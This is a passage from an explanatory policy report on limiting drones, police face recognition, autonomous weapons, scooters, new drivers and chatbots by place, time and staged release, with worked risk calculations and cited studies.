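Europe offers a better test because DJI changed its software in different countries at different times. Researchers could compare incursions in France and Germany with those in countries that still had the block in early 2024. They would need counts collected the same way in every country, and they would have to account for DJI starting with the countries that had the best official maps. Without such a comparison, DJI's claim of no added risk and its critics' prediction of more incursions both remain unproven.

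### Identifying the pilot instead

Remote ID is a radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position, along with the location of the pilot or the take-off point. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) dates the Remote ID rule to 2021, and registered drones have had to transmit since 2023, according to Runway Girl Network. Unlike a geofence, Remote ID does not restrict where a drone can fly, so any deterrent effect comes from the pilot's chance of being caught.

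A pilot who knows the rules and thinks only of the personal consequences will break them when

*b* > *qF*,

where *b* is the benefit of the flight, *q* is the probability of being identified and punished, and *F* is the penalty. Remote ID is supposed to raise *q*. But a pilot who has never heard of the restriction does not weigh any penalty, so raising *q* cannot prevent that flight. A block stops it anyway, provided that the map is right.

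Against someone determined to get in, though, an identification system is more useful than a geofence. That person can disable the drone's satellite positioning, which is one reason Welsh gave for saying that the geofence would never stop a bad actor. An identification system may still lead police to the pilot, unless its signal is off too. *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that DJI has warned of a pirated copy of its app that defeats both measures by opening restricted zones and turning off Remote ID.

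At present *q* is probably low. Flying's account of the ASSURE study mentions the signal's short range and low adoption. The flights are also short, which leaves little time to intervene. Drones under 250 grams, among the most popular with casual pilots, can fly with Remote ID switched off. Engadget reports that the drone in the Los Angeles collision was one of these. The FBI said it would have to use "investigative means", and DJI supplied the owner's email address and shipping details.

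That investigation identified the drone's pilot, who admitted owning it only after the FBI searched the house. He was sentenced to two weeks in prison, fined $9,500 and ordered to pay $147,000 in restitution, and the judge cited the need to deter others, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025). A well-publicised sentence may deter other pilots, but this one came months after the plane had gone out of service during a fire. If the drone had struck the cockpit or an engine, identifying its pilot afterwards would have been a poor substitute for preventing the flight.

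Unlike a block, Remote ID produces a record of ordinary flying. ASSURE's researchers compared its signals with the FAA's altitude limits near three airports and with approvals from LAANC, the automated system pilots use to request access to controlled airspace.

| Area | Drone flights in the mapped airspace | Flew above the FAA's mapped ceiling | Matched to a LAANC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 53% | 19% |
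| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 48% | 53% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 26% | 32% |

The table shows that large numbers of drones flew above the mapped ceilings while the old block was still in force, and the sensors could not detect drones that were not transmitting. An unmatched flight was not necessarily illegal, because some operators hold other kinds of FAA permission. The table is also not a fair test of DJI's geofence, which followed different boundaries. Regulators can use the table to decide where a restriction would help most.

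The two approaches can also work together. In the counter-drone team's cases, the block kept the drone on the ground while police went to identify the pilot. DJI's drones had both the block and Remote ID for a time, so the company did not have to choose between them.

### What the law requires

American law makes the pilot mainly responsible for staying out of restricted airspace. The FAA can close an area with a temporary flight restriction. Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports* gives the example of restrictions over 22 New Jersey communities in December 2024. Using a drone to interfere with firefighting is a federal crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $75,000. In controlled airspace the pilot needs permission, which the FAA's automated system, LAANC, can often grant immediately for flights up to the maximum altitude shown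 on the FAA's map. The FAA told NBC San Diego that it does not require manufacturers to install geofencing.

The pilot or an observer must also keep the drone in sight, with limited exceptions, as Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains. This limits where the drone can fly, because it has to stay near one of them. Companies that want to deliver parcels or inspect long power lines have to seek individual permission to fly drones out of sight.

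In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, known as Part 108. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2025), an operator would need approval for its intended area and would normally stay below 400 feet. This is closer to a robotaxi permit than to DJI's geofence, because the regulator approves the area before the service begins. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the rule to make long-distance flights routine if the FAA gets the safety arrangements right.

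*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Part 108 rule was not yet final on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline. A White House office had been reviewing the final text since July. The proposal would make crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position give way to these drones in some circumstances, though not when arriving at or leaving an airport or in the busier classes of controlled airspace. A pilot would probably struggle to give way reliably to a small drone that is almost invisible from the cockpit. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January.

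The EU regulates the drone itself more than the United States does. Under Regulation 2019/947, member states define zones where they prohibit or restrict drones, and publish them in a common digital format. Regulation 2019/945 requires drones in classes C1 to C3, which cover models of up to 25 kilograms, to have a "geo-awareness" function that loads these zones and warns the pilot of a possible breach. Manufacturers may also make the drone block such breaches automatically, but they do not have to. Drones in the lightest class, under 250 grams, do not need geo-awareness. As in the United States, routine flights must stay within the pilot's sight, and flights beyond it generally need an authorisation or a formal declaration.

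### A promise and a duty

DJI could withdraw its block in Europe because it had added the block voluntarily, but EU rules require some classes of drone to have the warning, so DJI has to keep it on those. In the United States, DJI removed the most restrictive part of its system without needing a hearing or anyone's approval.

A voluntary limit also covers only the company that adopts it. According to Videomaker's *DJI explains why it dropped no-fly zones*, Welsh complained that French and American manufacturers had not created comparable no-fly zones. However, Leswing reported in 2015 that DJI's rival 3D Robotics had introduced its own geofencing feature. DJI has about 70% of the world market, but a customer who disliked its restrictions could buy another brand. A legal duty on every manufacturer would have removed DJI's disadvantage.

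After a DJI drone crashed at the White House in January 2015, the company announced a mandatory update that would restrict flights within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington, and Senator Chuck Schumer urged the FAA to require such controls from all manufacturers, as Robohub's *Liability concerns for drone co's imposing technical measures* (2015) recounts. Schumer later introduced a bill to require them, but it stalled. Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer who specialised in drones, told Leswing that the industry's own measures might hold off "draconian legislation". Ten years later, DJI cited the lack of a legal mandate as a reason to drop the block. The voluntary restrictions may therefore have weakened the case for a law that would have kept them in place, though the bill might have failed anyway for other reasons.

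A mandate would have its own drawbacks. The government would have to keep an accurate map that every drone could read, and someone would have to unlock the zones for authorised users within minutes. Otherwise the law would perpetuate the delays that DJI's customers complained about. Rules are also slow to correct. The FAA missed its September 2024 deadline for proposing Part 108 by almost a year, whereas DJI could change its map with an app update.

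In August 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment in the US, proposed banning DJI drones with thermal cameras, laser scanners or spraying systems, including models it had already approved, as Popa (2026) reports in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*. The ban would depend on who made the drone and what it carries, regardless of where it flies. It could address security concerns about the equipment that geofencing would not, but it would not keep another manufacturer's drone away from a wildfire.

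## How does law limit face recognition and autonomous weapons by time and place?

In the European Union, police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority each time they use live face recognition in a public place, and the approval must limit the time, the area and the people sought. Governments have discussed similar limits for autonomous weapons but have not agreed on binding ones. The December 2025 draft would let the armed force concerned decide on each use.

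### The EU ban and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only if four conditions hold. The system has to identify people at a distance, by comparing their faces or other traits with a database, and do so without significant delay. The place has to be open to an indefinite number of people, and the purpose has to be law enforcement. The ban therefore doesn't cover unlocking a phone with its owner's face or a shop scanning customers on its own behalf to detect crime, although the shop has to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

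Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the wording of the exceptions. They allow police to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They also cover preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. Police may also look for a suspect in a crime on the Act's list if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The use must be strictly necessary in every case.

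None of these exceptions takes effect until a member state passes a law that adopts it. A country may adopt all, some or none of them, and it may set stricter rules than the Act's. The permitted set *P* for police therefore starts out empty, and a national law lets a judge add a few uses to it for a limited time. Cruise's permit, by contrast, let the company run its cars every night for two years.

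### A request for a missing child

Suppose a nine-year-old girl does not come home from school, in a country that has adopted the first exception. A witness saw her walking towards the central station at 4 p.m. At 5 p.m. the police want to compare her photograph with the faces passing the station's cameras.

The police first have to know which law applies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Commission's guidelines place a missing-person search outside the ban if the country treats such searches as administrative rather than criminal matters. The EU's general data protection law then governs the search. Here they suspect an abduction, so the AI Act's procedure applies.

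The police might ask to search only the station's cameras, only until 11 p.m., and only for matches to the girl's photograph. If they also want to look for a man seen with her, they need grounds to add him, probably under the exception for suspects. The judge must weigh the likely harm to the girl if the police cannot use the system against the effect on everyone else who walks through the station. The judge may approve the search only if the evidence shows that it is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to the period, area and persons strictly necessary.

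Before using the system, the police must also assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. In an emergency, the Act lets them register it afterwards, but they must still complete the assessment first, even when searching for a missing child.

If the police cannot reach a judge in time, they may begin the search at 5:10 p.m. and ask for approval afterwards, without undue delay and by 5:10 p.m. the next day at the latest. If the judge refuses at 9 p.m. because a conductor has reported seeing the girl on a train that left before the search began, the police must stop at once and delete all the data, results and outputs from the search. Article 5 gives the police at most 24 hours to request approval but sets no deadline for the judge's answer, so an urgent search could be over before anyone rules on it, and deleting the data would not undo a mistaken stop.

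Mistaken stops are likely even in a small search. Let *N* be the number of other people scanned, *f* the probability of a false match for each of them, *p* the probability that the girl passes a camera during the search, and *h* the probability that the system recognises her if she does. The expected share of alerts that are correct is roughly

*hp* / (*hp* + *fN*).

If 5,000 people pass each hour for six hours, *N* is 30,000. With *f* at one in 10,000, *h* at 90% and *p* at 50%, the police should expect three false alerts and 0.45 correct ones, so only about one alert in eight would be right. If they search twelve such stations for 72 hours, they should expect 432 false alerts, and only about one alert in 480 would be right, even if the girl is certain to pass a camera once. These figures are invented, but they show how limits on time and area reduce false alerts by keeping *N* small. This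 helps only if the police choose a place where the girl is likely to be.

Because the limits do not make matches more reliable, the Act separately restricts when police can act on a match. Police may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the system's output. Two trained people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Police must also notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority of each use. These authorities report every year to the Commission, which publishes totals.

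### National laws and the width of the exceptions

Each national law has to specify which exceptions the country adopts, which of the listed crimes count and who approves requests. The Future of Privacy Forum expects large differences between countries, though it names no country whose law already specifies all three. It also notes that police need a Commission template for the rights assessment. The Commission had not yet published that template when the Forum wrote.

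Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas observed in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that many countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, had simply copied the article on sensitive data from an earlier EU directive on police data into national law. The European Data Protection Board considers such copying too imprecise to justify processing biometric data. If a country did the same with the AI Act, its judges would have little guidance.

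Giannini and Tas also think the exceptions are too vague. The Act lists 16 types of crime, and none has a common European definition, so the same act could let police search for a suspect in one country but not in another. Italy, they wrote, had not put the crimes tried by the International Criminal Court into its own criminal law, so Italian police would be unable to use the exception for them.

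The worry about terrorist threats is harder to answer. The Act requires police to target a specific individual, but police trying to prevent an attack may not know who the attacker is. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the single-target rule as not applying to terrorist attacks. In that case, the limit on persons restricts police little, and the limits on time and area become the main restrictions.

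A larger gap is that the Act does not ban police from running face recognition on recorded footage. According to Verfassungsblog, police may ask for approval up to 48 hours after such a search without showing urgency, and they need no approval to identify a potential suspect. Adding a short delay would not make a live search retrospective, because "real-time" covers anything without significant delay. But a force that cannot get approval to scan a demonstration live could search the recording the next day. People deciding whether to attend may fear identification about as much either way.

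The Future of Privacy Forum is more favourable, regarding the overlapping requirements as a deliberate way to keep live scanning rare. That seems a fair description of the rules on live scanning. The public will find it hard to check whether such scanning is rare, though, because police register their systems in a part of the EU database that only the Commission and national supervisors can see.

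### Draft limits on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an expert group's draft dated 18 December, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

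The draft would prohibit the use of such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. To keep the effects foreseeable, states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake on its own. The prohibition is absolute, whereas the four limits are only measures that states "should" take.

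When a weapon is limited to certain target types, the commander knows what it might attack. Few civilian objects resemble an air-defence radar, but many resemble a military truck. Within those types, the weapon still chooses the individual target. According to a United Nations transcript, on the last day of the group's talks in September 2026 its chair distinguished between two cases: attackers pick out a particular formation, or they set a class of targets and the system decides what to strike within it. The second arrangement makes a weapon autonomous.

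Limits on duration matter because a commander's knowledge goes out of date. A road that held only tanks at noon may be full of refugees by evening. Limits on area matter because a commander can estimate the danger to civilians only in places that the force has observed. A limit on the number of engagements restricts how many attacks a weapon can make if its recognition software fails, although a single attack can still kill many people.

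These limits would have little effect if the weapon could change them, so the draft calls on states to ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. It also calls on them to ensure that either people can deactivate the system in time or it can disable itself. This shutdown requirement resembles the exit behaviour required of a driverless car, except that a weapon may have to reach a safe state after losing contact with everyone responsible for it.

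In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, the advocacy group Article 36 counted limits on targets, time, area and scale among the core elements of human control. It objected that the draft did not clearly require users to understand the weapon and its likely effects in the setting where they use it. A commander who does not know how a sensor behaves in fog can foresee little of the weapon's effects there, even in a small area. The December 2025 draft partly addresses this objection with provisions for realistic simulations and operator training.

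The December wording changed before governments accepted it. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists three more drafts from 2026, and the group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that on 3 September the chair removed a paragraph because some delegations thought its wording sounded like a treaty. The paragraph covered the manufacture of autonomous weapons, among other things. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but said they could work with the rest.

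### The decision of November 2026

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the convention's parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

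Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Russia had argued in September that existing law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye wanted any document to remain a framework of shared views, and objected to interpreting "control" as constant, direct human control of the weapon.

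Austria in effect answered the argument from existing law when it warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine that law. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, as Russia says, but they don't specify how long a weapon may search by itself, so two armies could apply the same principle with limits of ten minutes and ten days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the September text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The November decision leaves negotiations possible but does not require them.

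### Who approves each use

A European police force has to persuade someone outside the force that a face recognition search is necessary, and its request leaves a record that a court or regulator can later compare with what happened. Under the December weapons draft, the decision to attack would stay within the chain of command, and no outside body would approve it or be notified. The draft calls for legal reviews of new weapons and requires states to maintain "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, but outsiders would need some other way to check whether a weapon had stayed within its limits.

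There are practical reasons for this difference. A judge cannot rule on every attack during a battle, and an army will not tell its enemy where a weapon is about to search. A commander can still write down the permitted targets, area, duration and number of engagements before launch, and keep the weapon's log for investigators. Approval after an attack would be a poor substitute for prior approval because nobody can reverse a strike, whereas the police can at least delete the data if a judge later refuses to approve an urgent face search.

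### Why a small area does not make a target lawful

Suppose a weapon may attack armoured vehicles within an area of *A* square kilometres for *T* hours. Civilian vehicles that it might confuse with armour enter at a rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour, and it wrongly attacks a fraction *m* of them. If it may make at most *K* attacks, the expected number of wrongful ones is no more than the smaller of

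*K* and *mrAT*.

With *r* at 0.2, *A* at 10, *T* at 2 and *m* at 5%, the weapon would meet four such vehicles and wrongly attack 0.2 on average. Halving both the area and the time cuts the average number of wrongful attacks to 0.05. But *m* has not changed, so each civilian driver who enters the area still faces a 5% risk. The smaller limits will also exclude real targets. If the ratio of real targets to civilian vehicles stays the same, so does the share of attacks that hit civilians.

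A short duration also leaves less time for the facts to change between the commander's judgement and the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A short time limit makes that less likely, provided the commander was right about the bus in the first place.

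The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This restriction was no longer in the draft by July 2026. The ICRC also wants a complete ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier can be a lawful target one moment and wounded or trying to surrender the next, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using these weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

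## Do time-of-day limits reduce harm?

Researchers have collected very little data on the effects of rules that switch AI systems off at certain hours. Cruise's night-only permit had no comparison group, and Waymo turned down the Austin schools' request to keep its cars off the road during the school run. The closest test comes from rental electric scooters. They aren't AI systems, but the rental companies' software enforced the hours, so riders could not ignore the limit.

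### Helsinki and Tampere

In September 2021, Helsinki and its scooter companies stopped scooter rentals between midnight and 5 a.m. on Friday and Saturday nights. They also cut the top speed from 25 km/h to 20 km/h by day and 15 km/h on the other nights. In *Speed and Nighttime Usage Restrictions*, Pakarinen, Kobylin and colleagues (2023) compared injuries involving rented scooters from January to August 2021 with those from the same months of 2022, using ride data and records from the city's three public trauma hospitals.

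| | 2021, before | 2022, after |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries needing hospital care | 528 | 318 |
| Rides | 2.85 million | 3.41 million |
| Injuries per 100,000 rides | 19 | 9 |
| Injuries per 100,000 rides, 5 a.m. to midnight | 13 | 8 |
| Injuries per 100,000 km | 9.0 | 5.4 |

The odds of injury on a ride halved, and adjusting for the weather made no difference. But the night closure cannot explain the whole drop, because the daytime rate also fell, from 13 to 8, in hours when the only new restriction was the lower top speed.

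By a rough calculation, the night measures account for a little under a quarter of the avoided injuries. At the 2021 rate, the rides of 2022 would have led to about 632 injuries, 314 more than the actual 318. If the rate had fallen at every hour by the same proportion as in the daytime, there would have been about 389 injuries, which is 71 more than the actual number. Because the daytime rates are rounded, the true share of the night measures could be anywhere from about a tenth to just over a third. That share includes the effect of the slower speed on weeknights, so the weekend closure alone may account for less.

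Other things changed too. The average ride shrank from about 2.1 km to 1.7 km, which is why injuries fell by half per ride but only by 40% per kilometre. The summer fleet grew from about 6,100 scooters to 15,600. Riders had another year of practice, and newer scooters may have been safer. Pakarinen and colleagues thought these changes had only a minor effect, partly because the injury rate in Tampere, another Finnish city, had stayed about the same without major restrictions.

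Tampere also tried a weaker night limit in the summer of 2022. People could still rent scooters all night, but the scooters could go no faster than 15 km/h between midnight and 6 a.m. Liukkonen, Aarnikko and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Nighttime Speed Limits and Electric Scooter–Related Injuries*, found 17.34 injuries per 100,000 rides that summer, against 17.75 the summer before. Night-time injuries rose from 105 to 110, while total rides rose by 13%. With counts this small, the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 17% in injuries per ride, so the speed limit may have had a modest benefit that the study could not detect.

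The Tampere results make it less likely that a general improvement across Finland explains Helsinki's. They also suggest that slowing late-night riders down achieves less than taking their scooters away. In Helsinki, injuries fell significantly between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., and the share of patients known to be drunk fell from 38% to 31%. Those percentages are unreliable because about half the records had no information on alcohol, and the researchers counted those patients as sober.

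It is not very surprising that scooter injuries fall during hours when nobody can rent a scooter. How people who would have rented one got home matters more, but the Helsinki study left out anyone whose record mentioned a private scooter and did not count people hurt in cars.

### Atlanta and displacement

In August 2019, Atlanta banned scooter rentals from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. *The Effect of Nighttime Rental Restrictions on E-Scooter Injuries* (Anderson, Rupp and colleagues, 2021) examined records from one large hospital between June 2018 and August 2020 and found 380 patients whose injuries clearly involved an e-scooter. The share who arrived during the banned hours fell from 32% to 22%. The researchers tested the whole daily pattern of arrivals rather than the banned hours alone, and the change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). If the ban had no effect on arrival times, chance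 would produce a difference this large about one time in six. The study also had few patients from after the ban, so its result is inconclusive rather than evidence that the ban failed.

The share was still oddly high at 22%, given that the companies disabled their scooters remotely and compliance was nearly perfect. Anderson and colleagues suggest that some riders set off before 9 p.m. and were still riding afterwards. The hospital also recorded when patients arrived, which could be hours after they crashed. Some patients may have owned their scooters. We also can't tell from a share how many injuries the ban prevented. The rental companies' figures would not settle that, because riders reported fewer injuries to them than this one hospital treated.

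The same ban is the clearest example of displacement, in which a restriction shifts activity or harm to other times, places or products. Researchers at Georgia Tech compared car travel times inside the ban area with those in similar areas outside it, for 45 days before and after the ban began. Evening trips took 9 to 11% longer than they would have without the ban, and 37% longer around large sporting events. The ordinary delay added about three minutes to a typical 13-mile commute. The researchers concluded that people who could no longer rent a scooter had gone by car. Omar Asensio, who led the study, called the delay an "unintended consequence of the safety regulation", according to *Do electric scooters reduce car use?*, a summary from the US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the study.

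The comparison areas make this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after count, and the same method found no effect in the previous year, when there was no ban. The size of the effect is harder to believe. Atlanta had about 4 million scooter and e-bike trips a year, or 11,000 a day. In a city survey, 42% of riders said they would otherwise have gone by car. If a quarter of the trips took place in the banned hours, that would mean about 1,150 extra car trips a night, spread over 137 square miles. The travel data also ran from 7 p.m. to midnight, so two of the five hours came before the nightly shutdown. Some riders surely switched to cars, but something else may also have slowed the traffic.

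Whether displacement cancels out a safety gain depends on what people switch to. Let *h* be the expected harm from a trip that the limit prevents, *s* the share of such trips that people replace with another kind, and *a* the expected harm from a replacement trip. Each prevented trip then saves

*h* − *sa*.

Anderson and colleagues cite a study from Austin that put scooter injuries per mile at 175 to 200 times the rate for cars. If *a* is *h*/175 and *s* is 42%, switching to cars offsets only about 0.2% of the reduction in injuries. On these figures, the ban would still have prevented injuries, though other people would have spent more time in traffic. However, the average car trip is a poor guide to trips by people leaving a bar. Somebody who would have ridden a scooter home drunk may drive home drunk instead, which is more dangerous to others.

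A time-of-day limit on robotaxis could easily increase harm. Most passengers would probably take another car, so *s* is close to 1. The limit then reduces harm only if the driverless car is more dangerous at that hour than the car that replaces it, and at 2 a.m. the other driver may be tired or drunk.

### Night limits for new drivers

The best evidence on night limits comes from the restrictions many countries place on newly licensed drivers. Since July 2007, New South Wales, Australia, has barred most first-year drivers under 25 from carrying more than one passenger under 21 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Before the rule, crashes during those hours with two or more passengers under 21 made up 3% of first-year drivers' crashes but 18% of the deaths.

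Moore and Morris (2021), in *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers*, linked the state's licence records to its crash reports. They compared the targeted crashes with daytime crashes involving several passengers, to separate the rule's effect from the effects of safer cars and of other changes that began in the same month, such as more hours of supervised practice. The targeted crashes fell by 57%, and the number of people killed or injured in them fell by 50%.

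They also looked for displacement and found almost none. First-year drivers did not have noticeably more crashes alone or with one passenger, and any increase too small to detect would have offset at most 17% of the gain. Teenagers did not suffer more harm in cars with older drivers either. Crashes with several passengers also fell by 15% between 8 and 11 p.m., before the limit began, probably because an evening out with friends often runs past 11.

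The effect also continued once drivers were no longer subject to the passenger limit. Night crashes with several passengers were still 44% lower than expected in their second year of driving and 24% lower in their third. Moore and Morris used crashes that were somebody else's fault to estimate how much people were driving. Those crashes fell by about as much as the rest, so the drivers were making fewer of these trips rather than driving more carefully.

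American results are less encouraging. Gilpin (2019), in *Teen driver licensure provisions, licensing, and vehicular fatalities*, studied each part of the states' licensing rules separately. *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws, Teen Licensure, and Vehicular Fatalities*, a conference paper with the results, reports that night limits reduced the number of teenagers with licences by 9.4% but had no effect on deaths. NHTSA's *Graduated Driver Licensing Intermediate License Nighttime Restrictions* still gives these limits five stars, the agency's top rating for effectiveness.

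The weak American result may be partly because many states started their limits too late. Among drivers aged 16 or 17 in fatal crashes, 31% crashed between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to the CDC, the US public health agency, and 57% of that group crashed before midnight. In 23 states and the District of Columbia, the limit began at midnight or later. If crashes there follow the national pattern, a limit starting at midnight can cover at most 13% of this age group's fatal crashes. The New South Wales rule started earlier and restricted late driving with young passengers, but left new drivers free to go to work or drive home alone.

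Teenagers can also wait until a restriction no longer applies to them. Most American states impose these rules only on new drivers under 18. According to *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults*, strong licensing systems are associated with fewer fatal crashes at 16 but, in some studies, with more at 18. Some experts suspect that teenagers delay getting a licence to avoid the rules, and then start driving with less practice and no restrictions.

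Northern Ireland has just adopted a rule similar to the Australian one. The Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026) describes a limit on carrying passengers between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. for new drivers under 24. The scheme began on 1 October 2026, but its effects can't be measured before spring 2027, because new learners must wait six months before taking their test and people who were already learning have until the end of March to pass under the old rules.

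### How far people and machines compare

Night is dangerous for new drivers because they are more likely to be drowsy or to have been drinking, and because many have little practice in the dark, as NHTSA explains. Fatigue and alcohol don't affect software, but darkness may still make it harder for a car's cameras to detect a pedestrian, and that effect has to be measured for each system. Cruise's night-only permit in California allowed its cars out at almost exactly the hours when New South Wales restricts its newest drivers. Both choices were reasonable, because the Australian rule prevents trips when drivers are at their worst and the permit kept an unproven system away from crowds.

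In New South Wales, the crash rate of new drivers halved over their first year, so a limit that ends after a year roughly matches the fall in risk. But a robotaxi fleet improves when its maker changes the software, and an update can also make it worse, so the passing of a year is little help in deciding whether to lift the limit. There is also no reason to expect software to keep a good habit after the limit ends, as the Australian teenagers apparently did.

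The lesson about choosing hours still applies. A time limit can only prevent harm during the hours it covers, so a regulator needs to know when the harm occurs before setting them. The Austin schools knew this because their buses run on a timetable.

### Chatbots during China's entrance exam

The clearest time limit on an AI service so far applied during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam that China's school leavers sit over several days each June. In 2025 the makers of the country's main chatbots stopped them from answering questions about photographed test papers while the exam was on. Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognised photos but would not answer questions about a test paper.

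The companies did the same in 2026, when 12.9 million people registered for the exam, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reported that they planned to block photo questions only during the exam sessions from 7 to 10 June and to keep answering everyday questions. Homework apps for younger pupils would also restrict their answers.

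It isn't clear how much choice the companies had. Two Singapore education researchers called the 2025 shutdown voluntary (*It's time our exams caught up with the future*, NTU, 2025). But before the 2026 exam, the search company Baidu told a newspaper that it had "not yet received notice" of any restrictions (Shan, *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*, 2026). That wording suggests it was waiting for an instruction.

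On the first morning of the 2026 exam, two journalists tested the block by sending Doubao a picture of a mock paper from outside an exam centre in Shenzhen (伍 and 霍, 2026, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*). On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed during the exam and would return after each session. On a Huawei phone, it rejected the same picture as unacceptable, without mentioning the exam. Once the exam had begun, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused the picture. Four popular apps therefore refused an obvious request, but the journalists do not report typing the questions in as text, cropping the picture or trying a foreign chatbot.

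Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether the shutdown reduces cheating. It can only make a difference if a candidate gets a phone past the searches, gets a connection despite the jammers, photographs the paper unseen by the invigilators and cameras, and has no other chatbot to use. Few candidates can be in that position. The Singapore researchers thought the shutdown was "less about plugging genuine loopholes" than about sending a signal. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor in Beijing whom Shan quotes, argues that AI could magnify even the smallest loophole. One leaked answer can indeed reach many candidates, but that is a reason to measure the loophole rather than assume its size. A fall in the number of candidates caught would not show that the shutdown works, because the authorities tightened other checks at the same time. The companies could publish how many pictures of exam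 papers they refused in each session, and how many came from near an exam centre.

When China restricted AI tools during the 2025 gaokao, university students who were not taking the exam complained that they could not use the tools they relied on for their own work. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) quotes one who wrote that DeepSeek would no longer accept pictures, so "I have to download ChatGPT again". Someone trying to cheat could also switch to another product.

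Short blocks do less harm to students who use AI to study. Xinhua describes a student in Tianjin who photographs the questions she got wrong and asks an AI tool to explain them. If the block lifts after each exam session, she can still revise this way between papers, which a ban lasting the whole exam period would prevent. Blocks this short are possible only because millions of candidates sit the gaokao on a common national timetable. Ordinary school tests happen at different times in different places, so a block covering them all would shut pupils out of a chatbot for most of the school day.

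### Time limits for children

Limits for minors usually aim to protect sleep or reduce the total time a child spends with a chatbot. Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents set quiet hours when a teenager's linked account cannot use ChatGPT. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, capped open-ended chat for under-18s at two hours a day in the autumn of 2025, then ended it for them that November. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. A reminder is weaker than a limit because the child can ignore it and keep chatting.

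No published evaluations appear to have tested whether these measures improve children's sleep or wellbeing. The evidence from Australian drivers is only somewhat encouraging, because a teenager who cannot get a lift home with friends may stay in, but one whose chatbot closes at 10 p.m. can open another within seconds or use a parent's account. A useful study would have to record sleep and total screen time across all of a child's devices, since hours spent in the restricted app will fall whether or not the child goes to bed.

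## How are AI systems released in stages?

In a staged rollout, a small group or area gets the AI system first, and access expands only when a stated condition, called a stage gate, is met. For example, on 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A doctor checks the first patients' prescriptions closely and later ones less closely.

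Anyone planning a staged release has to decide who gets access first, what to measure, what result allows the next stage to begin, who makes that decision, and how to withdraw access. If nobody can withdraw access, a bad result can still stop the release from expanding, but people who already have access will keep it.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

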